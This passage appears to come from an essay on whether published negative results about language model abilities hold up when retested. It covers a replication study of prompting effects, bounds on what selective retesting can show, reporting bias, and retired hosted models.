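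The opposite worry is that some celebrated prompts don't work. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, three researchers at the University of Stuttgart tried five reported effects of prompting on six models in June 2024. They used 750 questions that they had checked by hand, 150 from each of five tests. "Let's think step by step" made no difference on average. Telling the model that it was an expert added about 1 point, as did emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career". Giving the question twice produced a significant gain only for the two Llama 3 models. (The fifth effect was a reported tendency to give worse answers to users who seem uneducated, and they didn't find that either.)

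Emotional appeals are one example of a prompting gain that shrank when rechecked. The original researchers reported a relative improvement of 115%, using the best of eleven appeals. The Stuttgart team averaged the original figures over all eleven and found an improvement of 4.42% on the same group of tasks.

Still, this doesn't show that the negative results of 2022 held up. On two of the five tests, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, asking for steps hadn't reliably helped in 2022 either. The newer models often wrote out steps unprompted, and on at least one test they already scored close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. With only 150 questions per test, the study could also miss fairly large effects in a single model. For example, Llama 3-70B's gain of 8.67 points on CommonsenseQA from the step-by-step phrase was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

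### What selective retesting can and cannot tell us

Suppose researchers have published 100 negative results. Others retest 20 of them and overturn 15, meaning that the original model succeeds when given a fair prompt. That is 75% of the retested results, but the share of all 100 that are wrong could be anywhere from 15%, if the other 80 all hold up, to 95%, if none do.

In general, if people have retested a share r of the results, and a share f of those fell, the true share overturned lies between

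rf and rf + (1 − r)

Here r is 0.2 and f is 0.75, so the limits are 0.15 and 0.95. The distance between them is always 1 − r, the share of negative results that nobody has retested, whatever the retests found.

| Share of the 80 untested results that would fall | True share of all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 95% |

The fraction of retested results that held up matches the fraction for all results only in the fourth row, where the untested results are just like the retested ones. In practice, the retested results are probably less likely to hold up than the rest, because people choose results that look suspicious. Perhaps the prompt was clumsy, or the task seems too easy for the model to have failed.

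Failed rescues also tend to go unreported. A researcher who tries thirty prompts without success has little to publish, while a success on the second try is enough for a paper, or at least a popular post. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) raises the same concern about scientists who report the time language models saved them but not their failed attempts. In the example, suppose people had also tried and failed to rescue 20 of the other 80 results without reporting it. Publishing those failures would lower the upper limit from 95% to 75% and leave the lower limit at 15%.

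That lower limit depends on all 15 rescues being sound. If three came from lucky prompts or from prompts that revealed the method, the limit drops to 12%.

One bias works the other way. A careful researcher who finds a prompt that works before publishing won't publish the negative result, so published negative results have already survived some prompting. The amount ranges from a single attempt to a systematic search, and researchers often don't report it.

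Companies also update and retire the models they host. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* points out that after an update, even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Only 7 of Iacono's 40 studies identified the exact version they had tested. Without the old model, it is hard to tell whether a later success came from a better prompt or a better model.

The famous cases can't establish what fraction of negative results held up either. Kojima and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step helped on eight of twelve tests, but those were standard tests, not a sample of published failures. Failures such as models' trouble reversing facts they have learned are well known partly because so many attempted fixes didn't work.

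Choosing which negative results to retest at random would help a great deal, even without more retests. If the 20 results in the example had been chosen at random and 15 were overturned, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all negative results that would be overturned would be about 50% to 90%. If 75 were overturned in a random sample of 100 from a much larger literature, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 83%.

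Much of what a study of this question needs already exists. Gringras and Salahshoor's collection could supply the papers, and Song and colleagues have called for a lasting set of failure tests that keeps old cases as it adds new ones. Anyone can store an openly released model and run the same weights years later, but failures reported in hosted models that no longer exist can't be retested on the same models.
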